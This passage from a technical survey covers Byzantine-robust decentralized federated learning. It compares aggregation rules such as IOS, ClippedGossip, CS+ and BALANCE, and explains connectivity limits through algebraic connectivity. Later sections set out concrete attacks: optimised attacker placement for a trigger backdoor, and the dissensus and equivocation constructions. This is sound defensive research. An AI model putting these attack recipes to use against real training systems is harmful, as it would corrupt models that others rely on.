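Wu and colleagues also show that poorly chosen weights give some nodes' data too much influence. Suppose a hub has ten neighbours with no other links, and every node takes an equal-weight average of all the vectors it holds. Each outer node gives half of its weight to the hub, so the hub's data count for 11/31 (35%) of the final result instead of 1/11. Neighbours can correct this by giving each other the same weight. The Metropolis–Hastings rule does this by setting w_ij to 1/(1 + k), where k is the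 number of neighbours of whichever node has more, and letting each node keep the rest of its weight for itself. In the example, every link then has weight 1/11. However, a Byzantine node can misreport how many neighbours it has, so Wu and colleagues suggest first running a separate protocol that maps the network reliably.

### Trimming and penalties

Yang and Bajwa adapted the coordinate-wise trimmed mean to sparse networks in two algorithms. ByRDiE uses coordinate descent, which updates one parameter at a time. BRIDGE uses ordinary gradient descent and trims every coordinate at each step. In both algorithms, a node discards the b largest and b smallest of its neighbours' values for a coordinate, where b is the maximum number of Byzantine neighbours it may have.

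Trimming discards a large share of the honest values when a node has few neighbours. To protect against two Byzantine neighbours, a node drops four values per parameter, at least two of them honest. If it has five neighbours, it keeps only one neighbour's value. He and colleagues note that trimming works only if every honest node has an honest majority among its neighbours and the network is dense. According to Guo and colleagues, neither algorithm filters out false values that are close to the honest ones.

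Peng and Ling (2020) replaced averaging with a penalty. Each node adds to its loss a total-variation term, a constant times the sum of the absolute differences between its parameters and its neighbours'. The slope of an absolute value is +1 or −1 whatever its size, so a neighbour that sends 1,000 pulls no harder than one that sends 2. This also limits the pull of honest neighbours, so models come together slowly. Since only the direction of each pull matters, an attacker does well by sending values that pull in the wrong direction. The method allows for honest nodes with different data, but its guarantee covers only strongly convex losses, and He and colleagues rate it as slower than SGD on a single machine.

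### Judging neighbours by distance

Wu and colleagues' own rule, iterative outlier scissor (IOS), removes whole vectors. A node computes the weighted average of all the vectors it holds, including its own, and discards the neighbour's vector farthest from this average. It repeats this with the remaining vectors until it has discarded as many as the maximum number of Byzantine neighbours it may have. Recomputing the average each time matters because one extreme vector can shift it so far that another outlier lies close to it. The guarantee holds only if the discarded vectors always carry less than a third of a node's total weight, and reaching agreement requires a considerably stricter limit.

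Wu and colleagues tested these rules on ten honest nodes in two groups, with two attackers. The nodes trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits, and each honest node had images of only one digit, so a node training alone would score 10%. In the sign-flipping attack, the attackers send the negative of the honest neighbours' average. In the isolation attack, they choose vectors that make a plain average equal the recipient's own model, as if it had no neighbours. The table gives the honest nodes' average accuracy in per cent. DRSA is a penalty method, and the clipping rule shortens differences from a node's own model to a fixed length.

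| Rule | No attack | Sign-flipping | Isolation | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 91.7 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 91.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 77.6 | 74.6 | 33.4 | 82.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7 | 72.0 | 58.5 | 77.9 |
| DRSA | 81.6 | 11.4 | 78.9 | 61.4 |
| Clipping, fixed radius | 91.7 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 91.1 |
| IOS | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 82.8 |

IOS is the only rule here that resists both sign-flipping and isolation, but against the A Little Is Enough attack it does worse than no defence. The false vectors in that attack lie close to the honest ones, so IOS probably discards honest models. In this test, each honest model is the only source for one of the digits.

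IOS also needs a good estimate of the number of Byzantine neighbours. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran it on 150 nodes, a fifth of them Byzantine. Its accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 10.9% under inner product manipulation, a class of attacks that includes sign-flipping. They attribute this to wrong estimates, which can make the honest models drift apart without limit.

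Nearest-neighbour averaging (NNA) is much like the faster variant of minimum-diameter averaging. Each node discards the f vectors farthest from its own and averages the rest. An attacker can't shift the reference point for these distances, because it is the node's own vector. Farhadkhani and colleagues combined NNA with momentum in MoNNA, but their analysis assumes that every node can reach every other.

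These rules all need a number of attackers to plan for. BALANCE, from Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, does not. A node accepts a neighbour's model x_j if

‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ 0.3 · e^(−t/T) · ‖x_i‖,

where t is the current round, T is the total number of rounds and 0.3 is the default setting. The permitted distance falls from 30% of the length of the node's own model to 11%, on the assumption that honest models grow more alike. The node averages the accepted models and then takes the midpoint between this average and its own model.

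Fang and colleagues prove convergence if the honest nodes form a connected network and draw data from the same distribution, although they also test the method on differing data. Some error remains because an attacker can always send something just within the permitted distance. The bound on this error is proportional to that distance divided by the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of sampling noise but raises this bound, so no learning rate removes both sources of error.

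### Testing neighbours' models on local data

Two models with similar parameters can perform very differently. Guo and colleagues therefore added a performance test in UBAR, originally called MOZI. A node first shortlists the neighbours whose models are nearest to its own. The number it shortlists equals its estimate of how many neighbours are honest. It then runs the shortlisted models on a batch of its own data, keeps those with a lower loss than its own model, and averages them. The shortlist saves time because running a model takes much longer than measuring a distance.

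Honest models can fail this test if the nodes hold different kinds of data. In *Basil*, Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021) gave nodes different kinds of images, and UBAR failed completely against attackers who sent random noise. UBAR also has no proof of convergence.

In Basil, an alternative by Elkordy and colleagues, the nodes take turns in a random order around a ring, which they agree on by shuffling the list of identities with a shared random seed. On its turn, a node has the latest models from the f + 1 nodes before it. Because f is the total number of Byzantine nodes, at least one of these models comes from an honest node. The node picks the model with the lowest loss on a batch of its own data, takes one gradient step from it and sends the result to the next f + 1 nodes.

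Since the order is random, a node can usually store fewer models. The method fails only if all the stored models come from Byzantine nodes, which requires a long run of consecutive Byzantine nodes in the ring. With 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, and ten stored models instead of 34, the probability that this happens anywhere in the ring is at most about 0.05%.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Basil was about 16 percentage points more accurate than UBAR under the random-noise attack, and it reached UBAR's best result in about 100 rounds instead of 500. The proof covers convex losses and identically distributed data, and it leaves an error proportional to the noise σ².

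Because the nodes take turns, a round takes longer with every node added, so Elkordy and colleagues also describe a version with several rings in parallel. Each node must be able to reach its f + 1 successors directly, which rules out networks with fixed physical links. For nodes with different data, Elkordy and colleagues propose that each node share about 5% of its examples before training. The examples travel round the ring, and each node adds its own and shuffles them to hide who contributed what. This anonymity fails if nodes collude, and they offer the data-sharing version as protection against faulty hardware and software rather than sabotage.

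### ClippedGossip

He and colleagues wanted a rule that copes with differing data on any connected network. Their algorithm, ClippedGossip, adapts centred clipping, with the node's own model as the reference point:

x_i ← x_i + Σ_j w_ij · clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)

Here clip(z, τ) shortens z to length τ if z is longer. If nothing is clipped, the update is plain gossip. An honest outlier keeps some influence, while a Byzantine neighbour j can move node i by at most w_ij · τ_i.

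The clipping radius τ_i has to balance two errors. Byzantine neighbours with total weight b can push the node by up to bτ, which favours a small radius. But clipping also shortens honest differences, and a difference of length ℓ loses at most ℓ²/τ. Let M be the sum of w_ij · ‖x_j − x_i‖² over the honest neighbours only. The total error is then at most bτ + M/τ, which is smallest at

τ = √(M/b),

where it equals 2√(bM). This is the radius behind He and colleagues' guarantee. No node can compute it, as Gaucher and colleagues note, because M covers only the honest neighbours, and a node that knew who they were would not need to clip. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a substitute that sets the radius from the distances to a node's closest neighbours. It comes out slightly smaller than the theory requires. They report that small changes in the radius made little difference, but no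 proof covers the substitute.

With the ideal radius, let V be the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean. One round of ClippedGossip reduces V to at most

(1 − γ + c√b)² · V

for some constant c, with γ in He and colleagues' definition. It also moves the mean itself by a squared distance of at most c²bV. Without attackers b is 0, and the first bound is that of plain gossip. If c√b is larger than γ, the bound no longer promises that the models come closer together.

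For training, He and colleagues require b to be at most of order γ². The squared length of the gradient at the honest nodes' mean model, averaged over the run, then falls to a level of order

b · ζ²/γ²,

or δ_max ζ²/γ² in their notation. This was the first such rate for general networks and for losses that need not be convex. Each factor has a plain meaning. The error grows with the attackers' influence and with the differences between honest nodes' data, and it vanishes if either is zero. Sampling noise slows the training down but leaves no permanent error, thanks to the momentum.

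A sparse network increases the error by the factor 1/γ². If every node can reach every other, γ is 1 and the error is of the same order as that of the best methods with a trusted server. For the ring of four nodes described earlier, 1/γ² is 2.25, and for the ring of twenty it is more than 900. On the larger ring, the condition on b also limits the Byzantine weight to the order of a thousandth. The next section examines how much of this increase in error is unavoidable.

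He and colleagues tested ClippedGossip on handwritten digits, with different data on different nodes and two attackers. One network was a random small-world graph, which has mostly local links and a few long ones, with ten honest nodes and γ = 0.084. The other was a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join, with nine honest nodes and γ = 0.131. The attacks included inner product manipulation, A Little Is Enough, and flipped labels and bits. ClippedGossip performed best throughout, ahead of the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs), the trimmed mean and MOZI. Most rules did better on the torus, which is better connected.

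These networks are very small, and the result depends on choosing the radius well. In Wu and colleagues' table, clipping with a fixed radius scores 49.0% under sign-flipping, the same as a plain average, which suggests the radius was too large to clip anything. They consider the choice of radius the method's practical weakness, because the right value depends on the task and changes during training.

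### Robust gossip

Gaucher and colleagues turned the idea behind ClippedGossip into a general recipe, called robust gossip, and found a radius that nodes can compute. Each node updates its vector by

x_i ← x_i − s · F(the differences x_i − x_j, with weights w_ij),

where s is the step size of the mixing and F is a robust substitute for the weighted sum. The weights on the links need not add up to 1 here, because s scales them.

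The recipe applies F to the differences rather than to the neighbours' vectors. Suppose honest node A holds 0, its honest neighbour B holds 8, and their link moves A up by 2. With equal weights in both directions, the same link moves B down by 2, so their average stays at 4. This holds for every link, however many neighbours each node has, so plain gossip on differences preserves the overall average. If nodes instead replace their vectors with a robust average of their neighbours' vectors, well-connected nodes get too much weight, as the hub did above, and the result is biased even without attackers. The bias disappears if all honest nodes have similar data, but persists on a sparse network where their data differ.

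A robust F disturbs the balance slightly, since it may shorten a difference at one end of a link and not at the other. Gaucher and colleagues limit the disturbance by a definition. Let z_1, …, z_k be the differences that a node computes and w_1, …, w_k their weights, and let S be any subset that leaves out a total weight of at most b. Then F is a (b, ρ)-robust sum if

‖F − Σ_S w_j z_j‖² ≤ ρ · b · Σ_S w_j ‖z_j‖².

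If S is the set of honest neighbours, the result must be close to the sum over S alone, and the permitted error must shrink to zero as the differences between honest nodes do. A clipped sum with a fixed radius τ cannot satisfy this, because attackers could still shift the result by up to bτ when all honest differences are zero.

The constant ρ measures the quality of the rule, and smaller is better.

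- The trimmed sum removes the longest differences, up to a total weight of b, and adds up the rest. It has ρ = 4. On a complete network with equal weights, it amounts to NNA.
- The practical clipped sum, CS+, clips at the largest radius τ for which the differences of length τ or more have a total weight of at least 2b. It has ρ = 2. At most half of that weight can be Byzantine, so honest neighbours with a weight of at least b are at least as far away as τ, and attackers can't push harder than these honest neighbours would.
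- An oracle rule clips at the radius beyond which honest differences alone have a weight of b. It reaches ρ = 1, but requires knowing who is honest. Whether a practical rule can do the same is an open question.

The ideal radius of He and colleagues gives ρ = 4, which matches the calculation above, since the square of 2√(bM) is 4bM. CS+ therefore has a better guarantee than ClippedGossip, and apart from an upper limit on b, it uses only information that a node has. The better guarantee matters for security because the Byzantine weight that robust gossip can provably tolerate is inversely proportional to ρ.

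In this example, a node holds 0, has two honest neighbours that hold 1 and 2, and receives a false 1,000 from a third neighbour. All links have weight 1, s is 1/4, and b is 1, which allows for one Byzantine neighbour.

- Plain gossip moves the node to (1 + 2 + 1,000)/4 = 250.75.
- CS+ looks for differences with a total weight of 2. The two longest are 1,000 and 2, so it clips at 2 and moves the node to (1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.25.
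- The trimmed sum drops the 1,000 and moves the node to (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, which is where the honest neighbours alone would take it.
- He and colleagues' radius is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, and moves the node to about 1.31. But this calculation already leaves out the false value. If the node included it, the radius would be about 1,000 and almost nothing would change from plain gossip.

The trimmed sum does best here only because the attacker's 1,000 is the longest difference and gets dropped. If the attacker sends −1.9 instead, the longest difference is the honest 2, so the trimmed sum drops that and moves the node to (1 − 1.9)/4 = −0.225, away from both honest neighbours. CS+ clips at 1.9 and moves the node to (1 + 1.9 − 1.9)/4 = 0.25. The correct value is 0.75, so CS+ is off by 0.5 in both cases, while the trimmed sum is exact in the first and off by 0.975 in the second.

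A node can also mix several times before computing its next gradient. With a server, one round removes all disagreement, but gossip needs many, and each gives the attackers another chance to shift the average. Gaucher and colleagues prove that the honest models still reach agreement, but their average may move by a squared distance of up to 4δV/(γ(1 − δ)²), where V is the initial spread, δ is 2ρb/μ2, and γ is their version of the spectral gap. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about as large as V itself. In training, extra rounds of mixing reduce the permanent error to order δζ²/(γ(1 − δ)) but require more communication. Since δ has μ2 in its denominator, this error depends on the network much as He and colleagues' bζ²/γ² does. Robust gossip improves on ClippedGossip with smaller constants and a computable radius, but its error is still larger on sparse networks.

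### Identifying the attackers

All these rules leave a permanent error if honest nodes' data differ, because they keep using input from Byzantine neighbours or discarding input from honest ones. Zhang and colleagues propose to identify the attackers once, cut the links to them and then train normally.

Training starts with any of the robust rules, which brings the honest models close together. Each node then sends its neighbours two gradients, computed on separate batches of its data. The recipient makes a robust estimate ĝ of the typical gradient and gives neighbour j the score

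S_ij = (g_j1 − ĝ) · (g_j2 − ĝ),

the inner product of the two deviations (leaving out a scaling matrix). For an honest neighbour, the deviations are independent noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. An attacker's two gradients both deviate in the same direction, which gives a large positive score.

A node can therefore use the negative scores to estimate how many honest neighbours are among the positive ones. Suppose six honest neighbours score −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and four attackers score 40, 45, 50 and 60. If the node accepts that an estimated 20% of the neighbours it cuts off will be honest, it looks for the lowest cut-off r at which the number of scores at or below −r is at most a fifth of the number at or above r. With r at 2, the counts are two and six, so the ratio is too high. Just above 2, they are one and five, which is within the limit. The node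 cuts off the four attackers and the honest neighbour that scored 3.

Afterwards, the nodes use ordinary weighted averages on the remaining links. Some links work in one direction only, which would give some nodes too much influence, so each node rescales its gradient steps to compensate. If the nodes have found every attacker and the honest nodes are still connected, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√(hK), where h is the number of honest nodes and K is the number of steps. This matches the best possible rate without attackers and leaves no permanent error.

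Zhang and colleagues tried this on 150 nodes, a fifth of them Byzantine, with UBAR, IOS or BALANCE as the initial rule. Honest nodes flagged all of their Byzantine neighbours in at least 99.3% of cases. On handwritten digits, between 3.6% and 39.9% of the flagged neighbours were honest, against a target of 20%, but the network was dense enough to tolerate these errors. Under inner product manipulation, identification helped most where the initial rule performed worst, raising accuracy from 10.9% to 97.4% with IOS, from 93.0% to 97.6% with UBAR, and from 97.2% to 97.3% with BALANCE.

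The method makes strong assumptions about attackers. Their gradients must differ clearly from honest ones, and in simulations with weak attacks the nodes missed some attackers. The later averages have no protection against a missed attacker, and accuracy dropped sharply in the runs where this happened. The theory also assumes that each Byzantine node has a fixed false data distribution, but a Byzantine node in the usual sense could behave perfectly until the test is over and then attack. Guo and colleagues had raised this objection to earlier defences that judge nodes by their past behaviour.

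The method also assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution. If they don't, both gradients of an honest node with unusual data deviate in the same direction, and the node scores like an attacker. But when the distribution is the same, there is less to gain from using the method. Zhang and colleagues show that the heterogeneity ζ² is then at most of order 1/N, where N is the number of examples on the honest node with the fewest. The permanent error of ClippedGossip, which they did not include in their comparison, is proportional to ζ², so it would also shrink as nodes collect more data. The test has no guarantee when honest nodes' data differ enough to make this error large.

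## How the network's shape limits the number of attackers tolerated

Better aggregation rules can bring the guarantees for sparse networks closer to those for fully connected networks, but cannot make them equal, because on some networks no rule can distinguish attackers from honest nodes.

### One liar beside a bridge

Whether a network can tolerate its attackers depends on the weight of their links to honest nodes. Counting the attackers is enough to determine this only if every node is linked to every other with equal weight. For example, if 20 honest nodes form a ring and one attacker is linked to each of them, the attacker is one node in 21 but sends a third of the vectors that each honest node receives.

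He and colleagues prove that two links are enough for an attacker if they are in the right place. Their network has two cliques, A and B, each a group of m honest nodes all linked to each other. One link joins A to B, and a single Byzantine node has one link to each clique. Every honest node holds 0 or 1, and the goal is to find the average of the honest values. There are two possible worlds, and all of A's nodes hold 0 in both.

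- B's nodes also hold 0, so the correct average is 0. The attacker poses as the gateway to a third clique, whose nodes all hold 1, and sends whatever messages such a clique would send.
- B's nodes hold 1, so the correct average is 0.5. This time the attacker simulates a clique whose nodes all hold 0.

In both worlds, A has one link to a clique of zeros and one to a clique of ones, and its nodes cannot determine which clique is real. They must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and any answer is at least 0.25 away from the correct average in one of them. Larger cliques don't reduce this unavoidable error, even though the attacker's share of the links falls from 2 of 93 with ten nodes per clique to 2 of 9,903 with 100.

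The proof depends on the attacker's ability to invent nodes. If A's nodes had a list of all participants and could check signatures, as in Lamport and colleagues' signed protocol, the attacker could add only one value of its own. For general networks, He and colleagues rule out such protocols because every node would need an identity that all the others know. They also note that these protocols are inefficient, since communication grows with the square of the number of nodes.

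### The breakdown condition

The weak point of that network is the bridge between the cliques. The algebraic connectivity μ2, the Laplacian eigenvalue introduced earlier, measures how weak such points are. It equals the smallest possible value of

Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ x_i²,

where the upper sum runs over the links between honest nodes, and the numbers x_i sum to zero without all being zero. The upper sum measures disagreement between neighbours, and the lower one measures disagreement overall. If μ2 is small, the network can disagree widely while most neighbours agree with each other. Suppose the h honest nodes fall into two parts of h_1 and h_2 nodes, and the links between the parts have total weight c. Giving all nodes in a part the same number shows that

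μ2 ≤ c · h/(h_1 · h_2).

For two cliques of ten nodes joined by one edge of weight 1, μ2 is therefore at most 0.2.

Gaucher and colleagues prove that robust gossip works if 2ρb is below μ2, where b is the Byzantine weight and ρ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. One round then reduces the honest nodes' average squared distance from their starting mean to at most

1 − s(μ2 − 2ρb)

of its initial value, where s is the step size of the mixing and may be at most 1/μ_max. Honest links bring the nodes together at a rate of at least μ2, and attackers can undo up to 2ρb of this. The practical clipped sum, CS+, has ρ = 2, so it needs 4b to be below μ2.

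They also prove that when 2b ≥ μ2, no algorithm can have a guarantee that holds for every network with those values of μ2 and b. The proof uses three cliques of m nodes each, with every node linked to k nodes in each of the other two cliques. One clique is entirely Byzantine, and the honest nodes don't know which.

1. Suppose clique 1 holds x, clique 2 reports x and clique 3 reports y. Clique 3 may be the liars, in which case all honest nodes already agree on x and any move would be an error. Clique 1 must therefore stay at x.
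2. Now suppose cliques 1 and 2 are honest and hold x and y. The Byzantine clique reports x to clique 1 and y to clique 2. Each honest clique is now in the position described in step 1, so neither moves and their disagreement never shrinks.

Here μ2 = 2k and b = k, so 2b = μ2. The two honest cliques cannot agree even when a large majority of each honest node's neighbours are honest. For example, with m = 100 and k = 1, every honest node has 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour.

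However, the result concerns the whole class of networks with the same μ2 and b, so a particular network beyond the threshold may still be safe. Gaucher and colleagues point out that some other property of the graph might prove that it is. A possible example is two cliques joined by a single bridge with no attackers next to it, where He and colleagues expect that an ideal rule could bring the honest nodes to agreement.

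Experiments by He and colleagues varied the Byzantine weight b and the connectivity γ separately. ClippedGossip's final error rose almost in proportion to b/γ², and neither b nor γ alone predicted it. Gaucher and colleagues trained 26 honest nodes on handwritten digits. The nodes formed two cliques, and each node had eight links to the other clique. This network has μ2 = 16, so CS+ has a guarantee up to b = 3, and the limit for any guarantee based on μ2 is b = 8. Gaucher and colleagues ran one test for each setting, with b from 1 to 11. CS+ was highly resilient, while the trimmed sum failed before b reached 8.

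### Three networks of 20 honest nodes

If all links have weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has. The table applies the two conditions to three honest networks.

| Honest network | Links | μ2 | Largest b with a guarantee for CS+ | b at which every guarantee based on μ2 ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 190 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Two cliques of ten, one edge between them | 91 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 |
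| Ring | 20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

On the complete network with 20 honest nodes, ten attackers make up a third of all nodes, which is the limit in the generals' problem. Other rules have guarantees against fewer attackers. The trimmed sum has ρ = 4 and is safe against two. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the guarantee for Wu and colleagues' IOS requires 8b√h ≤ μ2, where h is the number of honest nodes, so here it doesn't cover even one attacker. If nodes don't wait for late messages, CS+ has a guarantee against two attackers instead of four.

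The limits apply to the number of attackers among each node's neighbours, not to the total number of attackers. If each of the 20 nodes in the complete honest network is connected to four different attackers, 80 of the 100 nodes are Byzantine, but b is still 4 and CS+ keeps its guarantee.

The two cliques have almost half as many edges as the complete network, but their μ2 is less than a hundredth as large, and there is no guarantee against even one Byzantine neighbour. With c edges between the cliques, μ2 is at most c/5, so any guarantee against one Byzantine neighbour requires more than ten such edges, and CS+ requires more than 20. Connecting every node to three nodes in the other clique takes 30 edges and raises μ2 to 6, which is enough for CS+.

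The older condition, r-robustness, often gives a similar limit. If every node has k partners in the other clique, μ2 is 2k, and b reaches the spectral limit at k. LeBlanc and colleagues' trimming rule, W-MSR, also stalls at b = k, as in the earlier example with one partner per node. On the complete network, the sufficient condition for W-MSR allows six attackers alongside the 20 honest nodes, two more than CS+. But W-MSR only guarantees that the nodes agree on a number within the range of the honest nodes' values, which may be far from the average that training needs.

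He et al. argue that conditions based on counting paths or neighbours cannot easily account for link weights and do not show how fast nodes converge. Eigenvalues reflect both link weights and convergence speed. However, μ2 is a property of the honest subgraph, so calculating it exactly requires knowing which nodes are Byzantine. Gaucher et al. leave the mathematical relation between r-robustness and μ2 as an open question.

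### Agreement on a drifting average

Attackers can shift the average of the honest models in each round of gossip. Robust gossip limits each shift based on how far apart the honest models are, so the shifts shrink as the models converge, but they can add up.

The table applies Gaucher and colleagues' bounds to CS+ on the complete network of 20 honest nodes, with a mixing step of 1/20. The spread is the honest models' average squared distance from their mean. The drift is how far the mean may have moved from its starting point, in units of the square root of the initial spread.

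| Rounds | Spread left, 1 attacker | Drift, 1 attacker | Spread left, 4 attackers | Drift, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.45 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.79 | 33% | 3.6 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.81 | 1.2% | 7.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 8.5 |

These are upper bounds, and actual attacks may do less. But the guarantee may still be weak near the threshold. With four attackers, one round is certain to bring the honest nodes closer to the original mean on average. After many rounds they agree almost perfectly, but the point they agree on may be more than eight times as far from that mean as a typical node was at the start.

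*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two effects for nodes that combine rankings by plain gossip. In its bound, disagreement decays and contamination builds up at rates that depend on the network's eigenvalues. In a simulation with 3,000 nodes, the share of false rankings needed to change the result fell slightly between 10,000 and 20,000 exchanges. The paper's attackers are much weaker than Byzantine nodes because they submit a false ranking at the start and then follow the protocol.

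### Networks that fail without an attacker

A badly connected network can make robust rules fail even if every node is honest. He et al. tested this on a "dumbbell" network, which is two cliques joined by one edge. The nodes in clique A trained on the digits 0 to 4 and those in clique B on 5 to 9. They compare the dumbbell to continents that have dense internal networks but are linked only by an undersea cable.

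Clique A can learn the digits 5 to 9 only through the bridge. The node at A's end receives a single model from clique B, and that model looks like an outlier among the many from A. The geometric median, the trimmed mean and UBAR discarded B's model, so their accuracy stayed at 50%. ClippedGossip, which clips the model instead of discarding it, performed as well as plain gossip.

This failure is easy to miss if both cliques have the same kinds of data. He and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 using the geometric median and the trimmed mean. Averaging the models within each clique gave over 80% accuracy, but averaging them across both cliques gave less than 30%, so the cliques had settled on different models.

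He et al. then added one random edge between the cliques, which raised γ, as they define it, from 0.0154 to 0.0286. This cuts the number of rounds plain gossip needs to halve the slowest-fading disagreement from about 45 to about 24. Plain gossip and ClippedGossip converged faster, but the other three rules stayed at 50% because they discard two outliers as easily as one.

They also tried bucketing, which sorts the received vectors into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Bucketing alone raised the trimmed mean above 50%, but not to the level of ClippedGossip. It added one percentage point for the geometric median and almost nothing for UBAR. With both bucketing and the extra edge, every rule exceeded 50%.

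### Random links and random peers

He and colleagues recommend adding random edges to any network that uses ClippedGossip. They suggest γ = 0.35 with 10% attackers as a safe combination. This may be optimistic, because their proof leaves unspecified a constant that Gaucher and colleagues describe as large. The new edges can also lead to Byzantine nodes, which raises b along with μ2.

The network does not have to be fixed. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) describes Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), in which each node requests models from q randomly chosen peers in every round and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Nodes pull models because, if they pushed them, attackers could send false models to every honest node in every round.

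No honest node has a permanently bad position in this scheme, so the share of Byzantine nodes, f/n, matters again. A node's luck varies from round to round, and the robust rule works only if attackers supply less than half of the q + 1 models. El Mrini and colleagues therefore look for a number f̂ that is very likely to be the most attackers any honest node meets in any round. They call f̂/(q + 1) the effective adversarial fraction and prove that it stays below one half with probability p if

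q ≥ max{1/(1/2 − f/n)², 3n/f} · ln(4Th/(1 − p)) + 2,

where T is the number of rounds and h is the number of honest nodes. For a fixed share of attackers, q grows only with the logarithm of n, so each round takes a number of messages of order n log n instead of n².

This formula is very conservative. With 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, 200 rounds and p = 0.99, it requires 476 peers, more than the network has. With 100,000 nodes and the same share of attackers, it requires 683. El Mrini and colleagues therefore choose q by simulating the random draws. For the 100-node network, they used 15 peers and set f̂ to 7, so the effective fraction was 0.44 although the true share was 0.1. With more than ten attackers, the effective fraction would have exceeded one half.

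In their simulations of 100,000 nodes, it was enough for each node to contact 30 peers. This requires 3 million model exchanges per round, compared with 10 billion if every node contacted all the others. The margin is thin, since there is still about a 6% chance that, at least once in 200 rounds, some honest node draws a set of peers with an attacking majority. At this scale, they simulated only the draws, not the training.

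In training runs on CIFAR-10 with 20 nodes and three attackers, contacting six peers gave about 75% accuracy, as good as contacting all 19. RPEL was also much more robust than methods on fixed random graphs with the same number of links, especially when nodes had few links. In theory, however, contacting fewer peers reduces accuracy. The permanent error is of order (f̂ + 1)/(q + 1) times ζ². The first factor is 0.5 for the network of 100 nodes with 15 peers, and 0.11 if every node contacts all the others.

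RPEL assumes that every node can reach every other equally easily, so it does not suit sensors that can only reach nearby devices. It also requires a common clock and a way to sample peers uniformly from all participants. If an attacker can register many false identities, the fraction of nodes that are attackers, f/n, rises and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Where an attacker should sit

On a fixed network, the damage done by a given number of attackers can depend heavily on which nodes they control. In the network of two cliques joined by one edge, an attacker at either end of that edge disconnects the honest nodes in one clique from those in the other, and μ2 no longer gives any guarantee. An attacker at any other node leaves the edge between the cliques intact.

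Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, show how an attacker could choose nodes systematically. Their score, Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI), measures how much of the attackers' input reaches honest nodes over T rounds of plain gossip:

BPI = (1/h) · Σ_t Σ_i Σ_k (W^t)_ik,

where t runs from 1 to T, i over the honest nodes and k over the Byzantine ones. W is the matrix of mixing weights, and the entry (W^t)_ik is the weight that node k's vector has in node i's after t rounds. The score covers the attackers as a group, so it takes into account that two well-connected attackers may reach mostly the same nodes. A simple search adds one node at a time and then tries swaps, without any training.

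Gabrielli and Tolomei tested this on six kinds of network with 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine. The attackers planted a backdoor that made the model classify any digit as 0 if the image had a white square in one corner. On networks with a dense core and a sparse periphery, the backdoor worked in 17.0% of cases with randomly placed attackers and in 60.6% with the best BPI placement. Placing them on the nodes with the most links achieved 50.4%. But on networks that link nodes by physical distance, that strategy was slightly less effective than random placement (29.3% against 32.3%), while BPI reached 49.5%. A BPI placement was the most damaging on five of the six kinds of network and came within a percentage point of the best on the sixth.

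These tests used plain averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei also attacked BALANCE, the rule that rejects distant models, in networks of 20 nodes, four of them attackers. Moving the attackers from the positions used in Fang and colleagues' own evaluation, with nothing else changed, raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring.

The filter in these runs was more lenient than BALANCE's default. It accepted models whose distance from the node's own model was up to 150% of that model's length at first and 91% at the end, compared with 30% and 11% by default. The success rates might therefore be lower under the default setting. The comparison between placements is still fair, because both used the same filter.

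This casts doubt on many earlier test results, since most evaluations of robust rules placed the attackers at random or in fixed positions. A defence may have looked strong only because the attackers were badly placed. BPI assumes that the attacker knows the whole network and that the network's links never change. If nodes draw new peers at random in every round, as in RPEL, an attacker has no lasting position to choose.

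## Attacks that tell different peers different things

An attacker in a good position can also equivocate. Gossip requires a node to send all its neighbours the same vector, but the attacker can tailor each vector to its recipient.

Suppose three honest nodes hold 0, 6 and 12, and each averages its own value with the values it receives from the other two and from one attacker. If the attacker sends the same number z to everyone, all three compute (18 + z)/4, so the attacker controls the result but cannot stop the nodes from agreeing. If it instead sends −18 to the first node, 6 to the second and 30 to the third, the averages are 0, 6 and 12, so each node keeps its original value.

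The first node cannot detect the equivocation from the messages it received. It has one vector from each neighbour, and −18 could come from an honest node with unusual data. Honest models also differ during training, so the node has no correct value to check against. Recipients can detect equivocation only by comparing their copies, and in a sparse network two recipients may have no direct link.

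### Cancelling the pull of honest neighbours

The numbers in this example follow the dissensus attack, which He and colleagues designed for gossip. If b_i is the total weight that node i gives to Byzantine neighbours, each of them sends it

z_i = x_i − (ε_i/b_i) · Σ_k w_ik (x_k − x_i),

where k runs over the honest neighbours of node i. The sum is the step that honest neighbours would make node i take towards them. Dividing by b_i compensates for the attackers' limited weight. After a plain average, node i has moved by 1 − ε_i times the honest step. With ε_i = 1 it stays where it is, which is the isolation attack in Wu and colleagues' tests. With ε_i = 2 it moves away from its neighbours as far as it should have moved towards them. In the example, the attacker would then send −36, 6 and 48, and the nodes would end up at −4.5, 6 and 16.5. A smaller ε_i only slows agreement, but it keeps the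 false vector closer to the victim's own model, where a defence is less likely to clip or discard it.

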